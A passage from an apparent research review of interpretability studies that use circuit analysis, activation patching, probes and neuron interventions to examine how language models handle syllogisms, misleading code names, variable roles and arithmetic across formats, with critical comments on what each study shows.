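They also tested the circuit as a whole. Keeping its heads and fixing all the others at their average outputs fully restored the model's performance, while fixing the circuit's heads instead reduced it. Both results held when they replaced the letters with numbers, or "All ... are" with "Each ... is".

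The circuit is weaker evidence of dereferencing than it may seem, because the model can find the answer by elimination, without following a chain from A to B to C. The circuit suppresses B, and one of its heads seems to suppress A as well, which leaves only C. In a longer text with many unrelated premises, elimination would leave several candidates.

### How beliefs affect the circuit

Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. In some syllogisms the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." In others, at least one was false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." In both cases, performance fell without the circuit they had found with letters, so it was necessary. The circuit alone recovered much of the model's performance when the premises were true, but could not restore performance when at least one was false.

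If performance is lower without the other heads, those heads must on balance have been helping the model reach the right answer. The result therefore shows that the circuit is incomplete for these texts, but does not establish the paper's interpretation that beliefs interfered with the circuit.

In a second, more direct test of the influence of content, Kim and colleagues replaced only the first term of each syllogism, which should not affect the choice between the other two. The right answer's average lead over the shared term did not change when the terms were letters, but it fell by 0.66 when they were words. This effect varied widely between examples (a spread of 1.27). With words, the original first term had therefore been adding support for the right answer, probably through learned associations such as the one between "men" and "mortal".

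Associations of this kind can help as well as hurt, and accuracy in other models does not always follow the truth of the premises:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Pythia did much worse with words than with letters even when the premises were true, so conflict with beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. The Pythia and Llama models showed a suppression pattern like GPT-2 Medium's, but in Qwen the suppression happened at the end of the text.

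The circuit was also necessary and sufficient for the three other kinds of syllogism that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly at least 60% of the time. It was not sufficient for most of the eleven kinds with lower accuracy.

### Tracing a misleading word

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used activation patching to trace the effect of misleading comments and names in code. They wrote 45 short Python functions. One tested whether a number was even, and changing a single word in its comments or names suggested that it tested for odd numbers. They asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict the functions' output.

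Accuracy was between 73% and 89% when the words matched the code, and between 33% and 64% when they did not. Many wrong answers were the ones the misleading word implied. The researchers kept only examples that caused a conflict in at least one model, so the size of the drop is not typical of ordinary code.

They next patched the residual stream between the two versions of each text, one token and layer at a time. In the table, a score of 1 means the patch shifted the model's preference between the two answers fully to its value in the other version.

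| Place of the patch | Layers with the strongest effect | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Selected tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The end of the prompt | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

The scores near 1 are expected, because patching the changed word in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word, and patching the end of the prompt in a late layer is almost the same as changing the answer. The tokens in between are more informative. In the even-or-odd example, Qwen2.5-7B carried part of the signal at the 0 in the code's test for even numbers. The misleading word had therefore changed the model's state at the code itself, well before the model produced an answer.

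This is causal evidence that misleading words affect intermediate steps as well as the final choice. But the experiment does not identify the heads involved or show whether the model had computed the right answer elsewhere. Also, most of the conflicts concern what a function does rather than which value belongs to a variable.

### What a variable does, before and after renaming

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether renaming a variable removes information about it from a model's activations. The study used eleven categories from the psychology of programming that describe how a variable behaves. For example, a "gatherer" accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far. The researchers trained probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using real code in several languages.

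The probes had to distinguish a variable in a given category from a similar one outside it. Giving the variables neutral names lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 0.88. The AUROC of a classifier that saw only the spelling of the name fell from 0.60 to 0.49. The models therefore encode information about a variable's behavior that does not come from its name. That information could still come from other names or comments, which the renaming left unchanged.

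The probes were less reliable when the code changed. Vasson and colleagues edited programs to change how a variable behaved, for instance by removing the comparison that made it keep the best value. The probes gave the original a higher score than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, but still put about 70% of the edited variables in the old category.

Interventions gave little evidence that the models use these representations in a specific way. In Gemma 3 12B, removing directions associated with a category eliminated the behavior in 131 of 187 generated programs, but only 15 of those 131 passed their tests. In all three models tested, the rate of successful changes was not clearly higher than with random directions. The damage to the programs suggests the intervention disrupted code generation in general.

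### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Changing a problem's format alters it more than renaming its parts does. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. The smallest model got 21% of multiplications right in symbols, 48% in words and 73% in code.

Naganna and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons of the multilayer perceptrons in the later layers. They ranked the neurons separately for each format by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked high in all three. In Llama-3-8B, keeping only these neurons active in the later layers nearly restored full performance on addition and subtraction. Performance declined rapidly when they were switched off, while switching off random neurons had little effect.

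The same neurons therefore contribute to all three formats, but not always in the same way. Naganna and colleagues classified each neuron by the pattern it responds to, such as results in a certain range. On average, 31% of the shared neurons were classified identically in every format, though partial overlap was common.

The researchers then took problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

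Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But many of the neurons whose activations they copied encode the result, so the copying may simply supply the right answer. The original error could have occurred earlier, for example if attention heads moved the wrong numbers to the end of the prompt. Naganna and colleagues left the heads unchanged, so they did not test this. The experiment shows that different formats share late arithmetic components, but not that they share a binding mechanism.

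### Why errors follow a change of names

The simplest explanation is that names such as `previous_node` carry useful information that the rest of the code does not contain, so removing them can lower accuracy even if the model binds every variable correctly. The behavioral results fit this explanation, since neutral names did little harm when the code alone determined the answer. None of the renaming studies traced how models use this information internally.

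There is stronger evidence that learned meanings compete with the text. Misleading names cause errors that match their ordinary meanings, and patching shows that a misleading word changes the states that determine the answer. Replacing the irrelevant term in a syllogism also changed the model's scores. It is still unclear whether the competition stops a model from retrieving the right value or only outweighs that value in the answer.

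To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need to track one binding mechanism through the same program before and after a renaming that makes the model fail. No published study seems to have done this. Kim and colleagues come close by testing a fixed circuit with letters, numbers and words, but their circuit completes syllogisms and may not bind variables. Feng and colleagues' results on gender stereotypes suggest that both kinds of interference occur.

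The causal evidence that models fail on new tokens because they represent them poorly comes from small models. Lazić and colleagues restored performance on unseen names by freezing or resetting the embeddings during training. The random names that Bisharat and colleagues used differ in that they combine familiar tokens in new ways. Poor representations could also explain the models' trouble with symbols such as ★, but Marinov and colleagues did not examine the embeddings.

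Noisy retrieval is the least tested explanation for renaming errors. Patching experiments have shown that language models encode the middle ranks of a long list imprecisely, and that the signal from symbolic induction heads can weaken when the tokens change. Similar keys also cause more mix-ups in long texts. But the renaming studies did not vary how similar the names were or how many variables a program had, so the link between noisy retrieval and renaming errors is an inference. In the short functions that Le and colleagues used, neutral names lowered the two strongest models' scores by at most one point, which suggests that noisy retrieval matters little when there are few variables.
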